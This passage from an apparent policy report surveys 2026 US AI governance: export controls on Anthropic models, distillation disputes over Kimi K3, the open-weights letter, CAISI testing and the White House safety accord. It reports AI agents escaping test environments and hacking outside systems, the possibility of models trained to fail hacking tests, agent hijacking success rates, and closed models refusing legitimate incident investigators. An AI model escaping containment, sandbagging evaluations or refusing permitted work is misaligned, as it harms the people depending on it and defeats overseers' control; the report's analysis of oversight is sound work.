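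Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three promises by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring them and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

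Anthropic responded to the lack of criteria by starting work on a standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it proposed scoring each "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, on four questions:

- How much can an attacker do with it beyond what existing tools allow?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

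By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the others, because it involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued about the scores instead of each other's motives. But companies that sell the models are writing the scale, so the government would need its own testers to check the scores.

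The order also affected how other developers released their models. DW reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a government request. Cooperation remained officially voluntary, but after June a developer that refused such a request had to consider that the Commerce Department could stop its sales in an evening.

### Kimi K3 and the measures officials considered

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web programming, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Government tests soon showed that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but for everyday work it was a cheap competitor that would shortly be free to download.

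Trump's officials had considered acting against Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described several earlier plans, relying on unnamed sources:

- The Commerce Department would add Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
- The NSA and the White House cyber office would publish a warning, to discourage American companies from using Chinese models.
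- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department would restrict Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all of them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List. The administration held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

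K3 revived these ideas, partly because some officials who had opposed them had left. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones. But the government had not yet set detailed safety standards for American models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out.

### The accusation of distillation

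In April, the White House science office had already issued a memorandum against the "adversarial distillation" of American models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memorandum needed ways to hold offenders accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips. The link matters because a company that learns from another's model needs fewer chips to reach the same level. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) used this argument to support a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. By June, the bill had passed the Foreign Affairs Committee but not the full House, according to a bill tracker (US Congress, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

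The accusations became more specific after the release of K3, when the White House said Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also suggested that the company had got round the export controls on NVIDIA chips, and the Commerce Department was investigating, TechCentral.ie reported.

China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation was common in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* identifies this as the Chinese government's first direct reply to the charge against Moonshot. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the ministry meant that companies mostly distil their own models.

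The dates suggest that Fable's answers can explain only part of K3's success. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access before it released K3. That was enough time to collect many answers for the last stage of training, but hardly enough to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot may have spent longer learning from older Claude models. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that much of the credit belonged to Moonshot's staff, infrastructure and resources.

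### The industry letter

On 24 July, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among 25 companies and organisations that signed the open letter NVIDIA published in favour of open weights. Most of the signatories publish open models, sell the computing that runs them or build products on them.

The signatories first described the economic benefits of open models. They said a small firm can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices, and a customer that holds the weights can change suppliers without losing what it has built. They also argued that a few closed models would become "single points of failure", because a fault or break-in at one developer would affect everyone who relied on it. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing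 tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. On distillation, they wanted targeted legal action against unlawful copying and no broad limits on the technique.

A break-in that month supported their claim about defenders. After OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators needed a model to go through the attackers' code. American closed tools refused, according to The Next Web, apparently because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The investigators instead used the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. This is only one case, and a closed developer could have solved the problem by giving approved investigators a less restricted model, although investigators may not have time to apply for access during a break-in.

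OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the letter over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. OpenAI signed shortly after Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, called open weights "inherently decelerationist". According to ICLE, a law and economics centre that disputes this view, Ball's reasoning is that if anyone can download a good model for free, investors have less reason to pay for the next one. OpenAI could sign without abandoning that concern, because the letter did not ask any company to publish its best models.

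Published counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing. A commentary in Lawfare counted more than 230 besides NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta. The August version of the letter has about 270 names, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that a ban on their use by American businesses would not address the company's two main worries. The first is that an authoritarian state might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a state could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, so limiting what American companies could download would not help. The second is misuse by criminals or terrorists, who would ignore the ban.

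Amodei and the signatories agreed on more than the public argument suggested:

| Subject | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of open weights | Wider access, more competition and more control for customers | Agrees, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good |
| Control after release | The developer loses it | Agrees |
| Banning open weights | Opposes it | Opposes it |
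| Distillation | Targeted measures against unlawful copying | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on large-scale operations |
| Effect on safety | Openness helps outsiders to find faults and build safeguards | Not necessarily; tests should decide |
| Limits on models | Should respond to "real and demonstrated harms" | Mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Chips | No position | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China |

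The most important disagreement is about when to act. A developer of a closed model can wait for evidence of harm and then add a filter or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights. The letter concedes this, so it should have explained how its approach would deal with an open-weight model whose first serious misuse was a disaster. Amodei's approach deals with this better, but only if the tests apply to Chinese developers too. He admitted that China would have to take part and thought it might, at least on biological weapons, because they threaten China as well.

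Critics saw a commercial motive. Bill Gurley, an investor at Benchmark, wrote that open weights competed with Anthropic's strategy. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been the goal. The three measures Anthropic supports would also help its business. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow Moonshot and Z.AI, which publish some of the strongest free alternatives to Claude. Anthropic had supported chip controls long before K3 appeared, but the measures would still give it much of the commercial benefit of a ban.

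The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company had objected that the government was withdrawing a capability that other models already offered, and in July opponents of a ban on Chinese models made much the same argument. The comparison is fair when applied to bans, and Amodei opposed one. But Anthropic had been defending a model that it could monitor, correct and, as the June order showed, switch off within hours.

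### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House briefed developers on the review that Trump had ordered in June. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Officials did not plan to publish the evaluation framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

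Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the briefing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and even the developer's staff may have limited access to it.

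That last point is useful because a developer can otherwise use a dangerous model internally while officials are still testing it. But if a company submits only a nearly finished model, it has already set a launch date and spent most of the money, so it will be reluctant to make major changes.

Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that they might have to classify the tests but saw no good reason to hide how the process works. He was right to separate the two, because a developer that knew the exact hacking tasks could train its model to fail them, but it could not cheat by knowing who runs the review or how to challenge a decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text.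 On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it.

### The exemption for open weights

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Trump's order does not mention such an exemption, so officials must have added it while working out the details. Officials also told the companies that they might extend the framework to open models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

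The best argument for the exemption in August was that open models were less capable, as government tests of Kimi K3 had shown. A process designed for the models most capable of dangerous hacking could reasonably begin with closed ones. The exemption also spared American open developers, most of which were trying to catch up, from a delay that their Chinese competitors would not face. An article in Just Security revived the older argument that shutting down American open-weight development would leave the world's governments, universities and start-ups to build on Chinese models.

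But the argument about capability held for only a few months. By December, Britain's AISI had found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, one of the two models that the government had forced offline in June. A threshold based on capability would have accounted for this automatically. A separate exemption for open weights was unnecessary while no open model was good enough at hacking to qualify for review, and once one was, the exemption left out a model that the review was meant to find.

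Another reason to include open models in testing is that their release can't be undone, whereas officials can still ask for changes to a closed model after its launch. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry letter that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models and making access to the American market depend on the results. That would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, since it wants American customers. It would not stop criminals from downloading a model that failed, because they don't need permission from Moonshot or the government.

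Smaller and open-source developers complained about the exemption for a different reason. Nolan reports that they did not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model, and they feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. They also worried that a few large companies were helping to shape the rules in private meetings.

Letting open developers volunteer for review would have met this complaint with little downside. A company such as Reflection or NVIDIA could submit its model, wait up to 30 days and then publish the weights with the same claim to have passed a review. Chinese developers would probably not take part, so the review would still not cover most of the strongest open models. The government could test those after release, as CAISI already does, to warn defenders about what attackers can now use.

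### Where export controls can work

Reviews rely on the developer's cooperation, but export controls do not. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right chokepoints, because the developer loses control once it publishes the weights. A chokepoint is a place where a few companies control something that everyone else needs. The options become steadily worse as a model gets closer to publication:

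| Stage | What the government can control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Advanced chips, and the data centres that rent them out | Smuggling, and chips made in China |
| During training | Access to American models whose answers could help to train the new one | It is hard to tell a distiller from a busy customer |
| Finished but unpublished | Transfers of the weights abroad or to foreign staff | The United States has no such control over a model trained in China |
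| Published | Hosting, government purchases and business use at home | Anyone abroad can keep, copy and change the file |

Chips suit export controls best because they are physical objects that very few companies make. The R Street Institute explains that officials can track them by serial number. Files such as model weights have no serial numbers and can be copied exactly.

Publishing a model's weights also tends to put them outside the law's reach, as it did under Biden's diffusion rule. Another article in Tech Policy Press gives the practical reason, which is that nobody can contain the spread of a published model.

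Kimi K3 shows that the United States could use few of these controls against a finished Chinese model. American export controls did not stop Moonshot from publishing a model it had trained itself. Before publication, the government could try to limit the chips and American model outputs that went into the model, and afterwards it could tell American companies not to use it. Another Just Security article calls the status quo untenable but predicts that a ban would fail because people will already have saved the weights.

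Restrictions on use can still be worthwhile for other reasons. The same article cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. That is a good reason for the Pentagon not to let R1 write its software, but it has little to do with whether a criminal could use the model for an attack. CrowdStrike was among the first to sign the letter in favour of open weights.

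### What became of the proposed limits

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Of the measures officials had considered earlier, a public warning came closest to happening, when the NSA and two other agencies published their advisory in September on distillation by six Chinese companies.

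Congress focused on what the government buys. On 1 October two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's annual defence bill contained a similar rule for the Pentagon. That rule named ten companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and also covered "derivative" models made by fine-tuning, distilling or merging theirs. Neither measure had become law when Zhou described them.

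The rule on derivatives could affect many American companies. Two popular programming tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have already added models from Z.AI. A start-up that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen to review contracts could sell the product to banks but not to the Pentagon. It might switch to an American model for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions.

The companies did more than the government to counter distillation. In October Anthropic limited how API users can alter earlier parts of a conversation, because such changes could make Claude reveal more of its reasoning. It also started to detect bulk collection of answers, reduce suspicious accounts' quotas and charge for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic told customers that these measures had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, but admitted that they cost it revenue and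 could disrupt legitimate users. It asked other American developers to adopt similar measures, since distillers could otherwise move to the least protected service.

Chinese developers kept looking for ways round such defences. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported in November that Reuters had examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

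The government's strongest measure was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. For years, Chinese companies had rented NVIDIA processors in data centres abroad, which was legal because the chips never entered China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for such chips in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Because the licence applies to the chips, the department did not have to argue, as it had with Fable 5, that using a computer from abroad is an export. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John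 Moolenaar, welcomed the end of a "loophole".

A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported the first signs of an effect, citing people familiar with the two companies. Z.AI had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better defences against distillation, and the chip rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Both companies have reasons to exaggerate or play down such problems. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week.

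These two measures are close to what Amodei had asked for in July. They still let anyone publish and download weights, but if the reports are right, fewer strong Chinese models will be available to download in 2027. American customers who rely on free models would then depend more on companies such as Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA, whose open models were some months behind the Chinese ones at the end of 2026.

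## 2023 to December 2026: from NIST guidance to company auditors

The White House refused to publish its 2026 framework for testing AI models, but NIST has written AI guidance in public since 2021. NIST publishes drafts and takes comments from anyone, but it cannot make companies follow the guidance. In September 2026 President Trump chose a quicker and more private method, in which six companies promised him that they would hire outside auditors and agree on safety standards among themselves.

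### How NIST writes guidance

Congress asked NIST for an AI risk framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST asked the public for ideas that July, published a concept paper in December and two full drafts in 2022, and held workshops. More than 240 organisations contributed to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published on 26 January 2023.

The framework divides the work into four functions. A developer that wants to test an agent, a model that can operate software by itself, might apply them like this:

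| Function | What the framework calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies and clear responsibilities | A named manager has the power to stop the test |
| Map | An account of the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect | The team notes that the agent might reach the internet and other people's computers |
| Measure | Tests and other ways to assess the risks | The team counts how often the agent tries to leave the test environment |
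| Manage | Decisions about which risks to deal with and how | The company cuts the internet connection and plans what to do if the agent gets out anyway |

NIST breaks the four functions into 72 more specific outcomes but sets no pass mark for any of them. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, so the developer could record twenty escape attempts, judge that number acceptable and still be following the framework. This flexibility lets a hospital and a games company use the same document but gives an outside auditor little to enforce. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025) describes the framework as a guide to voluntary, consensus-based standards led by industry.

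State laws can give voluntary guidance legal weight. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's advice on generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

Public comment does not protect NIST from political instructions. Trump's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

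NIST has also tried to speed up the committees that write formal standards. In March 2025 it began a pilot project for "zero drafts", with AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets as its first topics. NIST collects suggestions, writes a preliminary text, takes further comments and hands the result to a standards body. The first draft, a set of templates for public documentation, appeared in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). That was sixteen months after the pilot began, and a standards committee still has to do its own work on the draft.

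### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. It could test the models and suggest improvements, but not delay a launch. The institute and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 by the end of 2024.

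Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its instructions now also included evaluating foreign models and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies. Lutnick also made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, as OpenAI had requested three months earlier.

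Much of the technical work continued. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent which, combined with another technique, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company has good reason to accept this kind of help voluntarily, because it learns of the flaws before criminals do. It might be less willing to cooperate if CAISI found that a model should not go on sale.

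Agents became a larger part of the center's work. In January 2025, still under its old name, it had tested "hijacking", in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Claude, while attacks the testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A standard that required a hijacking test without specifying the attacker's effort would let a company report either figure.

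CAISI asked the public about agent security in January 2026 and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative the next month. The initiative supports industry-led standards, shared protocols, and research on how an agent can prove its identity and permissions. CAISI's draft NIST guidance on automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also covers agents. The guidance is voluntary for companies.

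### What a test score means

CAISI has complained that many AI evaluations do not define precisely what they have measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid. Another NIST publication, summarised by Executive Gov, deals with part of this problem by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's score on the particular questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is the score it would get on the much larger set of similar questions that the test is supposed to represent.

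Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions about handling viruses. It asks each question several times, and the model always gets the same 70 right and the same 30 wrong. The benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, because repeating the test would change nothing. But a different 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The standard error from the choice of questions is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

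or 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 61% to 79% for the generalised accuracy. If the developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards at 75%, the score of 70% looks safe. The range shows that the developer cannot rule out having reached the threshold. It could write more questions to narrow the range, or add the safeguards anyway.

NIST points to generalised linear mixed models as a more precise method when evaluators specify them correctly. In a simple version, the model's chance p of answering a question correctly depends on its ability and on the question's difficulty:

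log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The evaluator treats the questions' difficulties as a random sample from a wider range. CAISI's rating scale for comparing open and closed models has a similar form. The calculation can't correct for a badly chosen sample. If all the questions come from textbooks, the result is weak evidence of practical laboratory skill.

### The November 2026 draft on uplift

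Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what people can do. On 24 November 2026 the center published draft guidance on measuring it. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI.

Measuring uplift, the gain in what people can do with a model's help, matters for open weights because marginal risk depends on it. It also has peaceful uses. In March, CAISI began working with OpenMined, which makes software for studying private data without copying it, partly to learn how to measure gains in workers' productivity.

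A randomised trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran with 153 novices is the most direct way to measure uplift. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose 33 guidelines for such trials, based on four kinds of validity from earlier research and a fifth principle about openness. Applied to the novices' trial, they raise questions like these:

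| Principle | Question about the trial |
|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion validity | Did it include enough people to detect a realistic effect? |
| Internal validity | Did AI cause any difference, or did the groups differ in some other way? |
| Construct validity | Do the laboratory tasks represent the skill that would worry a government? |
| External validity | Would the result hold for newer models or trained biologists? |
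| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Could another team check the data and run the trial again? |

A developer would have to answer the first question before recruiting anyone. In the trial, 5 of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, or 6.6%. Suppose the developer decides that a doubling to 13.2% would be serious enough to change its release plans. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

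n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The answer is about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The developer would then randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and record in advance which tasks count and how it will analyse them.

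For an open-weight release, the participants should also use a version of the model without trained refusals, because an attacker would remove them. Otherwise, the trial could show little uplift just because the model refused to help.

Such a trial is expensive and could take months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Companies will probably keep using written tests for most releases and occasionally run trials to check whether those tests have predictive value. If guidance called for a full trial before every release, companies would have a strong reason to ignore it.

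### Reporting to the White House

While the center was preparing this guidance, it stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the White House had also asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

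By then the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

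Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions, but said in a statement that Trump had established a task force on AI and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a test result. But publishing the results was the main protection against that, because outside researchers could compare them with their own. Without published results, a developer that passes a test cannot easily convince a sceptic, and the public may never learn that another developer failed. The center still publishes its methods, which is worthwhile, but a hospital or a legislator cannot tell from a method for measuring uplift, even a good one, what a particular model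 can do.

Companies also supply some of the center's tests. In October 2026 Scale, which provides data and evaluations to AI developers, published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark should help agencies judge how dangerous a model could be in chemistry. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so agencies have good reason to let someone else check the questions and scoring before they use the benchmark on Meta's models.

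### The White House accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

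1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by the model to get into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

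For an agent under test, the first layer might be software that blocks internet connections and alerts an engineer. The second team would try to get around the block. The auditor would repeat some of that team's tests and look for tests the team had missed. If managers ignored the results in order to launch on time, the auditor would tell the board committee.

The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will ignore safety warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A safety team that reports only to those executives can do little about such a decision. A board committee may also struggle if one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds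 most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who disagree with him.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for SpaceX's AI division and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Huang presented safety as compatible with innovation and as the way companies earn trust.

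Government figures were more satisfied. Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised its "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the accord as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them.

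The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. This allowed Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests, and Sacks, who did not want new regulation, to support the same text.

The American accord was a notable change for Meta, which in 2025 had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice. That code also calls for outside evaluation and for separate teams to manage and check risks. The accord is much shorter than the code, and no regulator enforces it.

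### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. Trump's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, and on 3 December its leaders met the six companies and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
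| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members, who check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The first commitment should be easy to meet, since the largest developers already employ safety teams. The last is weaker than the others because the companies only "aim" to meet it. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no completed audit by the following summer.

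The companies will write the standards. In September they agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company may set its own minimum in the meantime. According to the statement, the controls should monitor a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) and prevent the model from entering computer systems unexpectedly.

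### What an auditor could check in January

The timetable has companies hiring auditors a month before the standards are due. During that month, an auditor could use documents that already exist, but each has a gap:

| Document | What the auditor could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety framework | Whether the company did what it promised | Whether the promises were strict enough |
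| The EU's code of practice | Whether testing, security and incident reports follow the code | How much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI | Whether a particular model is safe |
| NIST's risk framework | Whether the company governs, maps, measures and manages its risks | What counts as a good result |

The new standards may not solve this problem either. Suppose a company's standard requires an engineer to review every alert from a test environment within 24 hours. An auditor examines 50 alerts and finds that engineers reviewed 47 on time. This measures compliance with the standard, but not whether the alerts would catch an agent that had found a new way out of the environment.

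The accord's third layer seems to require more than a compliance check, because the auditor assesses whether the controls work. On that reading, it is closer to the evaluations in the Massachusetts Senate's bill than to the Illinois audit that OpenAI preferred. An auditor could attack the test environment and report the results. But the company chooses the auditor, and neither the accord nor the December timetable sets up a licensing system, so a company that wanted a less demanding interpretation could hire an auditor willing to review only paperwork.

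Companies also pay their financial auditors, and those audits are still useful. But a separate body writes American accounting standards, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the auditors of listed companies. Under the AI accord, companies pay their auditors, but neither check exists. The audits have some value, because an experienced evaluator would lose its reputation by approving controls that soon failed in public. However, outsiders need to see the auditor's name, the tests and the main findings before they can rely on an audit, and the commitments do not include publishing this information.

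### Open-weight models under the accord

Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no exemption for open weights, unlike the White House's secret testing framework. The first layer applies during both training and deployment, so a developer of open-weight models could use it to check for dangerous abilities before release. After release, an auditor might report that a company had good controls over its own copy of a model, even though thousands of other copies had none.

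A larger gap is that the accord leaves out the developers of the strongest open-weight models, although it covers those of the strongest closed ones. Signatories Meta, NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI all publish some weights, but Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December, did not sign. None of the Chinese developers signed either. This coverage is reasonable for the incidents that led to the accord, which happened inside closed developers, but it does little about the misuse of downloaded models.

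### What follows a breach

A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that in early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies.

Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. In California, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. If it included the accord's controls in that framework and then neglected them, the state could seek up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic's leaked federal bill would override parts of such state law, which would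 make the voluntary accord more important.

The government can also pressure companies informally. After the Commerce Department's June letter forced Anthropic to take two models offline, none of the six companies could be sure of ignoring the White House without consequences. This uncertainty may encourage them to meet the deadlines, but informal pressure is a poor way to enforce a standard. A company cannot tell which breach would provoke a reaction, and officials could overlook a serious failure by a company they liked.

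### Practices written by the industry

Companies have written shared safety practices before. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised President Biden that outside experts would help test their models before release. A few days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research and best practices in advanced AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

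In 2025 the forum published reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, choosing risk thresholds, designing safeguards and using outside assessors. Its members also agreed that year to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing can be valuable because a company that discovers a new way for agents to escape can warn others before it happens to them, whereas an agency would probably learn about it later.

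The forum's reports could provide a starting point for the accord's standards, and SB 53 already gives industry-consensus practices a role in companies' safety frameworks. But the forum's members and the accord's signatories are not all the same companies. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the forum but did not sign the accord, while NVIDIA and Musk's AI company signed it but were not forum members in 2025. The six signatories will have to decide whether to use the forum's work or start again.

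They will also have to be careful about antitrust. Sharing a method for testing agents should carry little legal risk. An agreement to delay every new model by three months would be riskier, even if officials encouraged it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal government approval does not exempt an agreement among competitors from antitrust law.

The three ways of writing guidance differ most in who can see and influence the text:

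| | NIST guidance | Frontier Model Forum reports | Accord standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Government staff, with public input | Member companies, with some outside experts | The six signatories |
| Public comment on drafts | Yes, often for one to three months | No regular public comment period | None announced |
| Speed | Months or years | Months | About two months for the first minimum standards |
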